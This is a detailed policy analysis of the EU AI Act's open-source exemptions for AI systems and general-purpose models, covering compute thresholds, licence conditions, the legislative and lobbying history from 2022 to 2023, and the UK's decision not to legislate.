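Articles 53(2) and 54(6) come closest to what the 2023 campaigners wanted, because they cover people who publish model weights. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The largest Llama 2 model, trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, would meet both criteria. A model that only transcribes speech would fail the second, however much computation its training took.

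Providers of these models have four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- (a) keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request
- (b) give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

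Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b), which are to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts those based outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative in the EU to deal with regulators. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Developers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the Commission may later disagree.

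EU legislators reasoned that publication already provides much of the openness that documentation is meant to secure. In Recital 102, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, they wrote that open models should count as highly transparent once this information is public. They also cited the models' value for research, innovation and economic growth.

That reasoning does not extend to training data. Anyone can download a model's weights without learning which books or websites its developer copied. Recital 104, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this point, so open developers keep duties (c) and (d). The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect "reservations of rights", which are notices from publishers and other owners refusing permission to mine their work for data.

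### The threshold for systemic risk

The exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Recital 104 adds that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt providers of such models from their duties.

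The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. The largest Llama 3.1 model was well below the American threshold but is at nearly four times the European one.

The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start, so notice may be due before training ends.

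A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The best argument is that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects those capabilities to rise as technology improves, so an open developer that reaches 10²⁵ operations a few years after the leading companies may have a plausible case. The Commission will not accept that safeguards make the model safe. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which would end the open-source exemption for that model too.

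Further training by other people raises the question of who is responsible for a derivative model. The Commission's rough rule is that the person who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 that would be

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

operations. Few people outside the largest companies could afford that, so the rule protects nearly everyone who adapts an open model. But it also leaves a gap. Someone who cheaply removed a model's safeguards, as in the experiment NTIA cited, would fall far below a third, and the original developer would remain the only provider with duties.

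The Act met some of the campaign's demands. It gives open developers lighter duties below the compute threshold but not above it, and it does not require a licence or ban the publication of weights. The campaigners also wanted rules on uses rather than models, but they lost that point for the largest models, because the presumption of systemic risk depends only on how much computation the developer used.

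### Which licences qualify

Which models are exempt depends on how officials interpret the disputed term "open source". The European Commission gave its interpretation in guidelines dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

A licence must grant all four rights: to access, use, modify and distribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer, or to share any altered version on the same terms. The Commission lists several conditions that would disqualify it:

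- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a requirement for companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain a further licence
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The Commission also lets a licence restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids restrictions on what people use software for, so a model with such a licence can be open source under the AI Act but not under that definition. The Commission is stricter than the Initiative on other points, such as how the developer earns money.

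Charging for the model itself forfeits the exemption. Recital 103 also excludes components that developers monetise in other ways, including through technical support. Read literally, the recital would exclude many open-source companies, which give their software away and sell services around it, but the guidelines are less strict.

| Keeps the exemption | Loses it |
|---|---|
| Optional paid support | Support that users must buy to get access to the model |
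| A paid premium version alongside a free, usable one | Free academic use with a charge for commercial use |
| Publishing the model in an open repository | Offering it only on the developer's own website, with paid access or advertisements |
| Collecting personal data strictly for security, with no commercial gain | Making access conditional on personal data for other purposes |

Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's term for very small businesses, do not count as monetisation. A start-up can therefore earn money from its expertise while its model stays exempt, but it must let people use the free version without buying anything.

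### Three models, three sets of duties

Suppose a small European non-profit trains a language model with 7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. This takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, just enough for the model to count as general-purpose under the Commission's test. With half as much text, the model would have fallen below the threshold. The non-profit publishes the weights and instructions under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 and charges nothing. It then has to write a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with regulators if they contact it.

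The group may not have to do even that. The Act applies when someone supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. But a guide for developers on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), notes that models developed for research may be fully exempt. The Commission seems to have had similar groups in mind when it set the 10²³ figure. It changed an earlier proposal after deciding that its smaller example models, which non-commercial researchers had trained, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

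Suppose an American company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company lets people download and alter the model, but its licence requires any business with a very large number of monthly users to ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. That clause alone disqualifies the model from the exemption, so the company has all four duties in Article 53 and must appoint a representative in the EU, as if it had kept the weights private. The model would qualify if the company removed the clause and any other restriction that the Commission does not accept.

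A fully open licence would make no difference for a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, because the model would be above the threshold.

| Duty | Non-profit model | Llama-type model | Open model above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes, if the Act applies | Yes | Yes |
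| Summary of training content | Yes, if the Act applies | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes, if based outside |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes |

Some of the duties in the last column fit open models poorly. The Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, which makes sense before the developer publishes them but not afterwards. It also expects providers to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. An open developer can release a safer version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded, so most of its useful safety work has to happen before release.

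### The Code of Practice and acceptable-use policies

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. If developers sign it, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow it. Developers that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means and may receive more requests for information. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but refusing did not exempt it from the duties.

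The March 2025 draft of the Code made acceptable-use policies optional. These policies list what users must not do with a model, such as writing malware or impersonating people. The Open Source Initiative had objected to making them compulsory because its definition of open source rules out such limits.

Open developers whose models were trained with less than 10²⁵ operations could have ignored a compulsory policy, because they did not have to provide the documentation that would have contained it. Above that threshold, a developer that wanted to follow the Code would have had to give up a licence that met the Initiative's definition. The change removed that conflict without weakening the duty to assess and reduce risks.

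The Initiative made a specific objection and the drafters did what it wanted, so it probably had some influence. But this was a technical dispute about a voluntary document, well after the open letters of 2023.

### What the exemptions are worth

Critics often complain that the exemptions give open developers very little. In *Open Source et IA*, the French consultancy inno3 regards the exclusion as largely formal, because developers must still write a copyright policy and summarise their training data. For a volunteer group, these tasks can be harder than the ones it is exempt from. A group that collected its data from thousands of websites may not have recorded which of them reserved their rights, but it probably kept notes for its own use on how it trained and tested the model.

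The argument for keeping those duties is that publishing a model's weights doesn't disclose its training data, so there was no good reason to exempt open models. A novelist has the same interest in finding out if a developer copied her books, whether the model is open or closed. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* takes a middle view, welcoming the Act's recognition of open source while warning developers that the exemptions are "not blank cheques".

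The exemption also spares some developers more work than others. Without it, a university laboratory in Canada that released a model commercially would need to appoint a representative in Europe, keep technical documentation up to date and answer questions from companies that build on its model. These tasks would add little work for a large company with lawyers in Brussels.

Others complain that the exemptions make the Act more complicated. A developer has to work out whether it has released a model, a system or a component, whether its activity is commercial, whether its licence qualifies and whether it makes money in a way that affects the exemption. OpenUK gave the example of an open-source emotion-recognition system tested in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. The provider may be exempt from some duties at that stage, but the legal position of the people using the system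 is harder to establish. The guidelines answer many of these questions for models, but they leave others to case-by-case judgment and could change after a court ruling. Small developers might have preferred a simpler rule, even if it was slightly less generous.

A more serious criticism is that the exemptions reward "open washing". Developers qualify by publishing a model's weights and some information about it, but they need not publish the training data or code that others would need to reproduce it. A company could be excused from giving regulators details of its training and testing because it had been open about other things. The Commission excludes models with Llama-type licences, which prevents the most obvious abuse, but this rule concerns what users may do with a model rather than how much they can learn about it.

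This criticism is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the exemptions are nearly worthless. A company that saves only some paperwork and the cost of a representative has little reason to pretend to be open, and the exemptions don't cover the largest models. The incentive is probably strongest for mid-sized companies whose models fall just below the threshold, because the technical file is a real expense for them and they might value the official label.

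### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers who can no longer establish what was in the training data do not have to retrain these models, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the same deadline applies to the models' training content summaries.

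*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the open-source exemptions in Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged. It also removed the Commission's power to make codes of practice binding on everyone by formally approving them, so the Code for general-purpose models remains voluntary.

The amendments affected Article 25(4), which covers suppliers to high-risk systems. Suppliers can now be fined for breaking it, so the exception for open-source tools and components matters more, and developers of general-purpose models, which the exception excludes, face more risk. The current text also lists AI models among the things that suppliers provide. A copy from the law firm activeMind.legal, apparently of the older wording, does not list them, but that version already excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception.

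Developers of high-risk systems now have more time to comply. Their main duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source recruitment tools from the duties for high-risk systems, but most of those duties will not apply to them until December 2027.

New prohibitions took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Open-source systems are included because Article 2(12) never exempts prohibited practices. A provider breaks the rule if it intended the system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable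 measures to prevent it.

This addresses abuse that NTIA had documented with small open models, which neither compute threshold would cover. How far it applies to open developers will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Someone who further trains an image model to produce such pictures and publishes the result as a working system is clearly covered. The original model's developer may not be, particularly if it released only weights rather than a complete system. In a recital, the legislators accepted that what a provider can reasonably do after discovering misuse depends partly on how it released the system, and gave open-source releases as an example.

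## Who won the EU exemptions

The AI Act's exemptions for open-source systems and for open-source general-purpose models have different histories. A European Parliament committee adopted the earliest version, which covered both, in September 2022, before the campaign began. Parliament removed the protection for general-purpose models in its spring 2023 drafts, and they regained part of it that December, near the end of the negotiations.

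The European Commission drafts EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Enough drafts of the AI Act leaked or became public to show roughly when each exemption appeared.

### The drafts up to June 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated high-risk uses of AI and did not distinguish between open and closed development, according to Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*. A developer could publish a model without taking on duties unless someone used it in a high-risk product.

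In 2022 national governments added "general purpose AI" to the draft AI Act, apparently to give duties to developers whose systems other companies adapt. In August Alex Engler warned in a Brookings article (2022) that the change would create legal liability for people who released open models. Open Future traces the whole debate about open source in the AI Act to his article. The Council kept the change in the position it adopted late that year, which exempted small and medium-sized companies and providers that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses, but not open developers as such.

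Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI) approved an opinion on the Act by 17 votes to 1 on 5 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The opinion would have exempted open-source AI systems until someone supplied them for payment, including payment for technical support, according to Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022). Most duties would then have fallen on whoever put the system on the market, not on the original developer. JURI could only advise, because two other committees were in charge of the text.

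Those committees rewrote the exemption over the winter. Their draft of 23 March 2023 survives because campaigners attached it to a letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023). The draft exempted open-source "components", meaning software, models and data, unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Article 2(12) of the final Act has the same three exceptions. The draft also excused open-source suppliers from helping companies that build high-risk systems, as Article 25(4) now does, and encouraged them to publish model cards. By March 2023, then, the draft already contained nearly everything the final Act offers to open-source systems and components.

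The last sentence of the March exemption excluded general-purpose models. The two committees kept that exclusion in their 11 May vote, as did the full Parliament in June, though by then they called these "foundation models". A new Article 28b gave the developers of such models a long list of duties. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) attributed the stricter approach to the arrival of GPT-4, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and Google's chatbot while Parliament was still drafting.

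| Text | Open-source systems and components | Open general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No special treatment | Not regulated as such |
| JURI opinion, September 2022 | Exempt until someone charges for them | Exempt on the same terms |
| Council position, late 2022 | No special treatment | Regulated, with exceptions that did not depend on openness |
| Parliament draft, March 2023 | Exempt, with three exceptions | Excluded from the exemption |
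| Parliament position, June 2023 | Much the same | Excluded, with all the duties in Article 28b |
| Trilogue compromise, 7 December 2023 | Exempt unless, for example, high-risk or prohibited | Exempt from most duties below 10²⁵ operations |

### Jordan Maris and the exemption for systems

Jordan Maris has claimed that he "was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act while he worked for the EU. He wrote this in a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, probably in spring 2025.

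Maris was by then the Initiative's policy analyst in Brussels. Open Source Initiative's *Jordan Maris joins OSI* (2024) says he was previously a senior parliamentary policy adviser and had worked with members of the Parliament for three years, including on the AI Act. The announcement does not name his employer, but he posted articles on the website of Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal. In one of them, listed under *Posts by Jordan Maris*, Melchior describes herself as her group's lead negotiator on the AI Act in the JURI committee. She belonged to that committee from July 2019 to July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Karen MELCHIOR*. He therefore very likely worked for her, and three years there would put him in Parliament by the time of the 2022 vote.

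Maris's own account fits the JURI vote better than the final negotiations. In a February 2025 talk, *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (Maris, 2025), he described a young adviser who asked "what about open source?" as talks on the Act were closing, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the JURI vote and a year before the December 2023 compromise. Slides from an earlier talk, *Open Source in EU policy* (Maris, 2024), seem to date the exemption to early 2023, when the other two committees were rewriting it. Both dates are before the open letters of spring 2023.

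Maris stood to gain from the story, since his job was to represent open-source developers in Brussels. But he also called the question a "terrible mistake" and the exemption "imprecise", because companies had exploited it to call restricted models open source. The only other insider he quotes is an unnamed adviser who told the Initiative "we added an exemption". In April 2025 a group of MEPs wrote to the Commission that Parliament had added the exemption (Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, 2025). The group included Axel Voss, who drafted the JURI opinion, and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two chief negotiators on the Act. Both were in a position to know, but Maris had said that the Initiative was supporting such a letter, so it is not independent of him. It also does not establish what part he played.

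The JURI opinion is better corroboration because it shows that an exemption appeared where Maris probably worked, at about the time he describes. It does not show who wrote the exemption, and an adviser to one political group could only have proposed a clause, which Voss and the other groups would still have had to accept.

Outside advocates had little time to prompt it. Engler's article appeared twelve days before the vote, when the committee must have largely settled its text, and GitHub's position paper, *EU AI Act* (2022), came out six weeks after the vote. Advocates had more opportunity over the following winter. The campaigners obtained the unpublished March draft, so they were in touch with someone close to the negotiations and could have suggested changes to earlier versions.

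The wording of the March draft's open-source exemption is not evidence that campaigners influenced it, because Parliament's staff could have adapted text that the Commission had already published. The draft treats charging for support as commercial activity, along with using personal data for anything but improving security, compatibility or interoperability. This test closely follows the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The draft's recitals also cite an estimate that open-source software contributes between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU economy. Campaigners used the same figure, but it comes from research for the Commission.

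Most of the credit for Article 2(12) therefore belongs to people inside Parliament, quite possibly including Maris, and some to the Commission officials whose wording they borrowed. The Council's position had no such exemption, so Parliament's negotiators still had to get governments to accept it, and public support may have helped. In July 2023, GitHub's Shelley McKinley praised the exemption in Fortune (2023) as protection for people who build AI components in the open, but the clause had already been in the drafts for months.

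### The campaign against Article 28b

The 2023 campaigners cared mainly about models. In mid-April eight organisations, including GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and LAION, wrote to Benifei, Voss and two other MEPs. The organisations accepted most of the March draft but asked Parliament to delete the sentence that excluded general-purpose models.

The letter gave an example of what the new duties could mean for a small group. EleutherAI had released a set of 16 language models for researchers who study how a model changes during training, with 154 saved versions of each. If every version counted as a separate model, the group would have to make

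16 × 154 = 2,464

entries in an EU database, although it did not offer any of them as a product. Parliament kept the sentence.

LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, dated 28 April, had even less chance of changing that vote, because it followed news that members had already agreed their position. LAION wanted legislators to distinguish models that a company offers as a service, like ChatGPT, from models that anyone can download, and to exempt downloadable models "where appropriate" from rules meant for services. LAION also asked for duties in proportion to risk, a better definition of general-purpose AI, and public supercomputers on which European researchers could train large open models.

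The text Parliament adopted was also inconsistent. Article 28b applied to foundation models "provided under free and open source licences", yet Recital 12b said that posting open-source components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market, the step that triggers most duties in EU product law. Recitals are not legally binding, so a developer who relied on this one would have taken a risk. In *Grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of proposed amendments, Stability AI similarly complained that the binding text excluded models from an exemption the recitals seemed to offer.

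On 26 July six of the organisations behind the April letter addressed the trilogue negotiators. Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future set out five requests in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, and went through Article 28b to explain which duties a volunteer project could not meet:

- A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law.
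- Independent auditors could be expensive, though outsiders can already examine an open model.
- Only the owner of the computing cluster can measure how much energy the training used.
- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI itself had no legal existence for almost its first three.

EleutherAI and the other signatories proposed basic duties for every foundation model, open or closed, covering risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that exceeded a threshold, which a new AI Office would set based on research. This was a more modest demand than in April, when the same six groups had wanted open models back inside the exemption.

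### France, Germany and Italy

By the autumn Parliament and Spain, which chaired the Council, were working on a tiered scheme of their own, with strict rules for "high-impact" foundation models. The talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy would not accept the scheme. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, which they called "mandatory self-regulation", according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The French and German governments argued that binding rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss, told the IAPP that when he left the room he thought the law had at most a 10% chance.

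Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) blames this on lobbying by Mistral and by Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and published its article days before Parliament's final vote, so the article was advocacy, but much of its evidence is specific. Mistral had only 22 employees. It met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act within about two months of its founding in April 2023. Its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. The Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, and that French senators criticised his role.

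Mistral and another start-up, Dust, were also invited to dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Polu may have been boasting, and he did not say what the announcement was.

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should cover applications of AI and not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same position. Some open-source campaigners also wanted rules on uses rather than models, but Aleph Alpha had its own reason, since such a law would also have left out the closed models it sold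 access to.

The Observatory's broadest figure is that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, but its article does not give the total number of meetings. The figure also groups together companies with opposing aims, possibly including OpenAI and Hugging Face. It covers only the Commission, whereas the November dispute was between Parliament and national governments. It shows that companies had better access than other groups, but it is little evidence of who obtained a particular clause.

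The Observatory does not mention the open-source exemption. Its account explains why governments wanted lighter rules for foundation models in general, and the exemption could have been a by-product. Unlike Mistral's allies, some of the July paper's signatories had accepted binding duties that the three governments now rejected.

Mozilla sought a compromise while the talks were stalled. It supported tiered, binding rules and suggested letting small companies and non-profits that release advanced open models apply to have some duties waived. One of its reasons was that outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones.

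### What the December compromise gave them

Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models during a 22-hour session that began on 6 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a leaked document that the news site Euractiv had seen. The document exempted open models with public parameters from most of the rules. Their developers would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and would still have any duties for systemic risk and responsibilities towards other companies in the supply chain. Reuters also saw a leaked proposal, and reported the wider exemption for open-source AI that was neither high-risk nor used for a prohibited purpose (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*).

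The negotiators reached agreement on the whole Act late on 8 December. The table sets the campaigners' requests beside the law that followed.

| Request | In the final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April letter: stop excluding general-purpose models from the exemption | Open models have a separate, narrower exemption | Partly granted |
| LAION: exempt open models from rules meant for closed services | Exempt from two documentation duties, but only below the systemic-risk tier | Partly granted |
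| LAION: proportionate duties and a better definition of general-purpose AI | Two tiers of duties; legislators kept the term and defined it | Partly granted |
| LAION: public supercomputers | Not in the Act | Refused |
| July paper: define AI components | A recital describes them, but the list of legal definitions omits them | Partly granted |
| July paper: no duties for building components together and posting them publicly | True for most components, but not for general-purpose models | Partly granted |
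| July paper: an AI Office that works with open-source developers | An AI Office inside the Commission, with no place reserved for them | Partly granted |
| July paper: let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Research is exempt, but this kind of testing is not | Partly granted |
| July paper: basic duties for all foundation models, more for some | Two tiers, with open models excused from some of the basic duties | Granted, and exceeded |

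The last row is the most informative. The July paper offered technical documentation, data governance and risk assessment even for open models. Under the final Act, an open developer below the threshold does not have to prepare the documentation, and no developer below it, open or closed, has a general duty to assess risks. Open Future, one of the six signatories, objected to excusing open models from transparency duties because it thought the lack of an agreed standard for open-source AI invited open washing. Creative Commons, another signatory, was more positive in *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include*, but also said that the group had not wanted blanket exemptions. These criticisms suggest that the campaigners did not write the exemptions themselves.

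Much of the relief the six groups obtained applied to closed models as well as open ones. They had objected most strongly to the quality management system, and the final Act does not require one for any general-purpose model. It also does not require independent audits of models below the threshold. The three governments are the more obvious cause of these changes, since they had pressed for fewer duties on everyone and could hold up the law.

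Governments did not get everything. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to general-purpose models "seems to have prevailed", because the rules stayed binding and codes of conduct would only supplement them. Corporate Europe Observatory thought France, Germany and Italy had largely succeeded, because negotiators had deleted most of the duties in Parliament's version. These judgements are compatible, since Parliament kept binding rules but secured strict ones only for the largest models, and gave up much of what it had wanted for the rest.

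### Who won the exemption for models

The campaigners asked for special treatment of open models in April and July 2023, before it appeared in December. They had not made their case in time for the systems exemption.

The wording gives the campaigners some support, because the exemption is based on a principle they had proposed, though its terms are easier. Article 53(2) treats publication as a substitute for documentation. The Mozilla Foundation had proposed almost the same thing by the end of 2022, in a policy brief that Open Future quotes and endorses. It recommended leaving out non-commercial open models if "the information necessary for compliance is made available to downstream actors". The negotiators accepted publication of the weights and instructions, which do not show how the developer trained and tested the model, although a company that builds on it may need to know. The July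 paper's signatories also counted information about training data as part of openness, but the negotiators did not make that a condition of the exemption.

None of these accounts identifies the person who put the clause into the compromise. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", but this does not show that he asked for the exemption. Mistral had reason to want it because it had published the weights of its first models that autumn. But in February 2024 it released a more powerful model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, so an exemption limited to open models would not have covered its plans.

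The strongest argument for the campaign's influence is that negotiators could have helped Mistral differently. The Council had offered relief to small and medium-sized companies in 2022, and a similar clause would have suited Mistral, which had 22 employees. Negotiators tied the relief to open licences instead, so it also helped volunteer groups and universities, which had no comparable access to Macron or Scholz. Governments' resistance made some concession likely, and open-source advocates had spent a year explaining why it should go to open models.

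Mistral's role is hard to classify because the company both supported the campaign and had its own access to the French government. Mensch signed Mozilla's joint statement in October, as did the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. If Mistral's private lobbying counts as part of the campaign, the campaign did more to win Article 53(2) than the letters and papers suggest. But Mistral's allies in government also asked for relief for closed models, which most of the open-source groups had not requested.

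The clause may also have come from Parliament, whose negotiators had been protecting open-source components since 2022 and had a draft exemption ready to extend. They would have given up little by exempting open models below the threshold, because OpenAI and Google kept their leading models closed and would not have benefited. The working drafts that Spain circulated between 10 November and 6 December could show whether the proposal came from Parliament or from one of the governments.

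## Why the UK did not legislate

The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, but British developers must comply with it when they offer models in the EU. Since 2023, Conservative and Labour governments have discussed binding rules for the most capable models, but neither had introduced a bill by September 2026. Researchers cannot compare drafts of a bill, as they can with the AI Act, so evidence about the campaign has to come from policy papers and parliamentary hearings.

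### Leaving AI to existing regulators

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI, a statement of policy that often precedes a bill. It asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medical devices, to apply five principles to AI, and did not propose a new regulator. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) summarises the principles as safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. Regulators had no legal duty to follow them, though ministers expected to introduce one later.

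This approach addresses the use of AI rather than the model behind it. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, later illustrated the weakness with a hypothetical case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that turns out to discriminate. The tool's maker had built it on a model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. If a rejected candidate brings a claim, the law usually holds the accountancy firm liable, sometimes the tool's maker, and rarely the company that trained the model, although that company may be best placed to fix the fault.

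The white paper met three of the campaigners' four demands: developers needed no licence, could publish weights freely, and faced rules mainly when someone used AI for a particular purpose. The fourth, lighter duties for open developers, had little relevance because ministers had put no new duties on any developers.

The campaigners cannot have originated this policy. LAION sent its first open letter to the European Parliament a month after the white paper came out, and Sam Altman did not propose a licensing agency to Congress until May. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, credited the AI Council, an expert advisory body set up in 2019. He told the Lords committee in November 2023 that without it "the White Paper would not have been written in that form", according to UK Parliament's transcript.

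### Sunak's turn to frontier risk

Over the next few months Sunak became more concerned about the dangers of the most advanced models. The committee's report traces the change through a series of announcements:

- 24 April: £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models
- 7 June: plans for a global summit on AI safety
- 18 June: a technology entrepreneur, Ian Hogarth, as head of the taskforce
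- 7 July: the end of the AI Council
- 7 September: a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on evaluating risk
- 1–2 November: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" to focusing narrowly on safety and security risks. This was the period when British policy posed the greatest danger to open developers, because a prime minister who believed that the next models might be very harmful could have demanded official approval before release, as Altman had suggested in Washington.

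Sunak chose voluntary testing instead of legislation. In a speech on 26 October he said he would not "rush to regulate", although he ultimately wanted governments to work with partners to ensure AI systems were safe before release. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked seven leading companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did so before the summit.

The Bletchley summit opened the day after Mozilla published its joint statement on openness. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and several governments and companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after deployment. The AI Safety Institute was to do this testing for Britain, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. It could not block a release, and the government stressed that the institute was not a regulator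 and would not certify any model as safe.

These arrangements suited closed developers better. Before the summit the government published a guide to nine safety practices, which included keeping model weights secure and monitoring users for misuse. A developer can do neither after publishing its weights. The testing agreements fit open models more easily, because the institute can examine a model before the developer publishes it. Camrose told the committee that the open-weight developer Mistral was one of the companies on the list.

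The voluntary approach also works only while there are few developers to negotiate with. The government acknowledged that agreements would be much harder to rely on if many more companies built highly capable systems. Open release makes that more likely, because companies that cannot afford to train such a model can download one and develop it further.

### What ministers said about open models

Camrose appeared before the committee on 28 November, four weeks after the summit. He said that the government did not object to legislation in principle, but that the evidence to support it, particularly on frontier AI, did not yet exist anywhere in the world. He expected binding requirements eventually but gave no date.

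The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, asked Camrose whether the government was "open to open source". He replied that it was open to evidence. If AI could be frozen in its current state, he said, ministers would be very much in favour of open source, but they worried about what would happen if models ten times as powerful fell into the wrong hands. He accepted that open models helped smaller companies to compete. When Stowell began to sum up the government's position, he interjected that it was "wrestling with" the issue.

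The February 2024 response to the white paper consultation was a little warmer towards open release. Ministers wrote that it had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability" and that they were committed to defending the value of openness. But they saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models before deployment, including any that might be released openly, and thought the results could affect "the deployment options available". Presumably a model that did badly might have to stay closed. Ministers also planned to ask experts, "Should certain capabilities trigger controls on open release?"

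Ministers also made a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These duties might have included managing risks, disclosing training data and preventing misuse. They suggested deciding which models to cover by combining training compute with tests of dangerous capabilities, and adjusting the thresholds as the technology advanced. This would have partly met the campaigners' complaint about fixed compute thresholds, but the duties would still have depended on the model rather than on how it was used.

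However, the government set itself demanding conditions for legislating. It would have to conclude that:

- existing measures were no longer adequate
- it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks
- it could not rely on every relevant company to carry out voluntary measures
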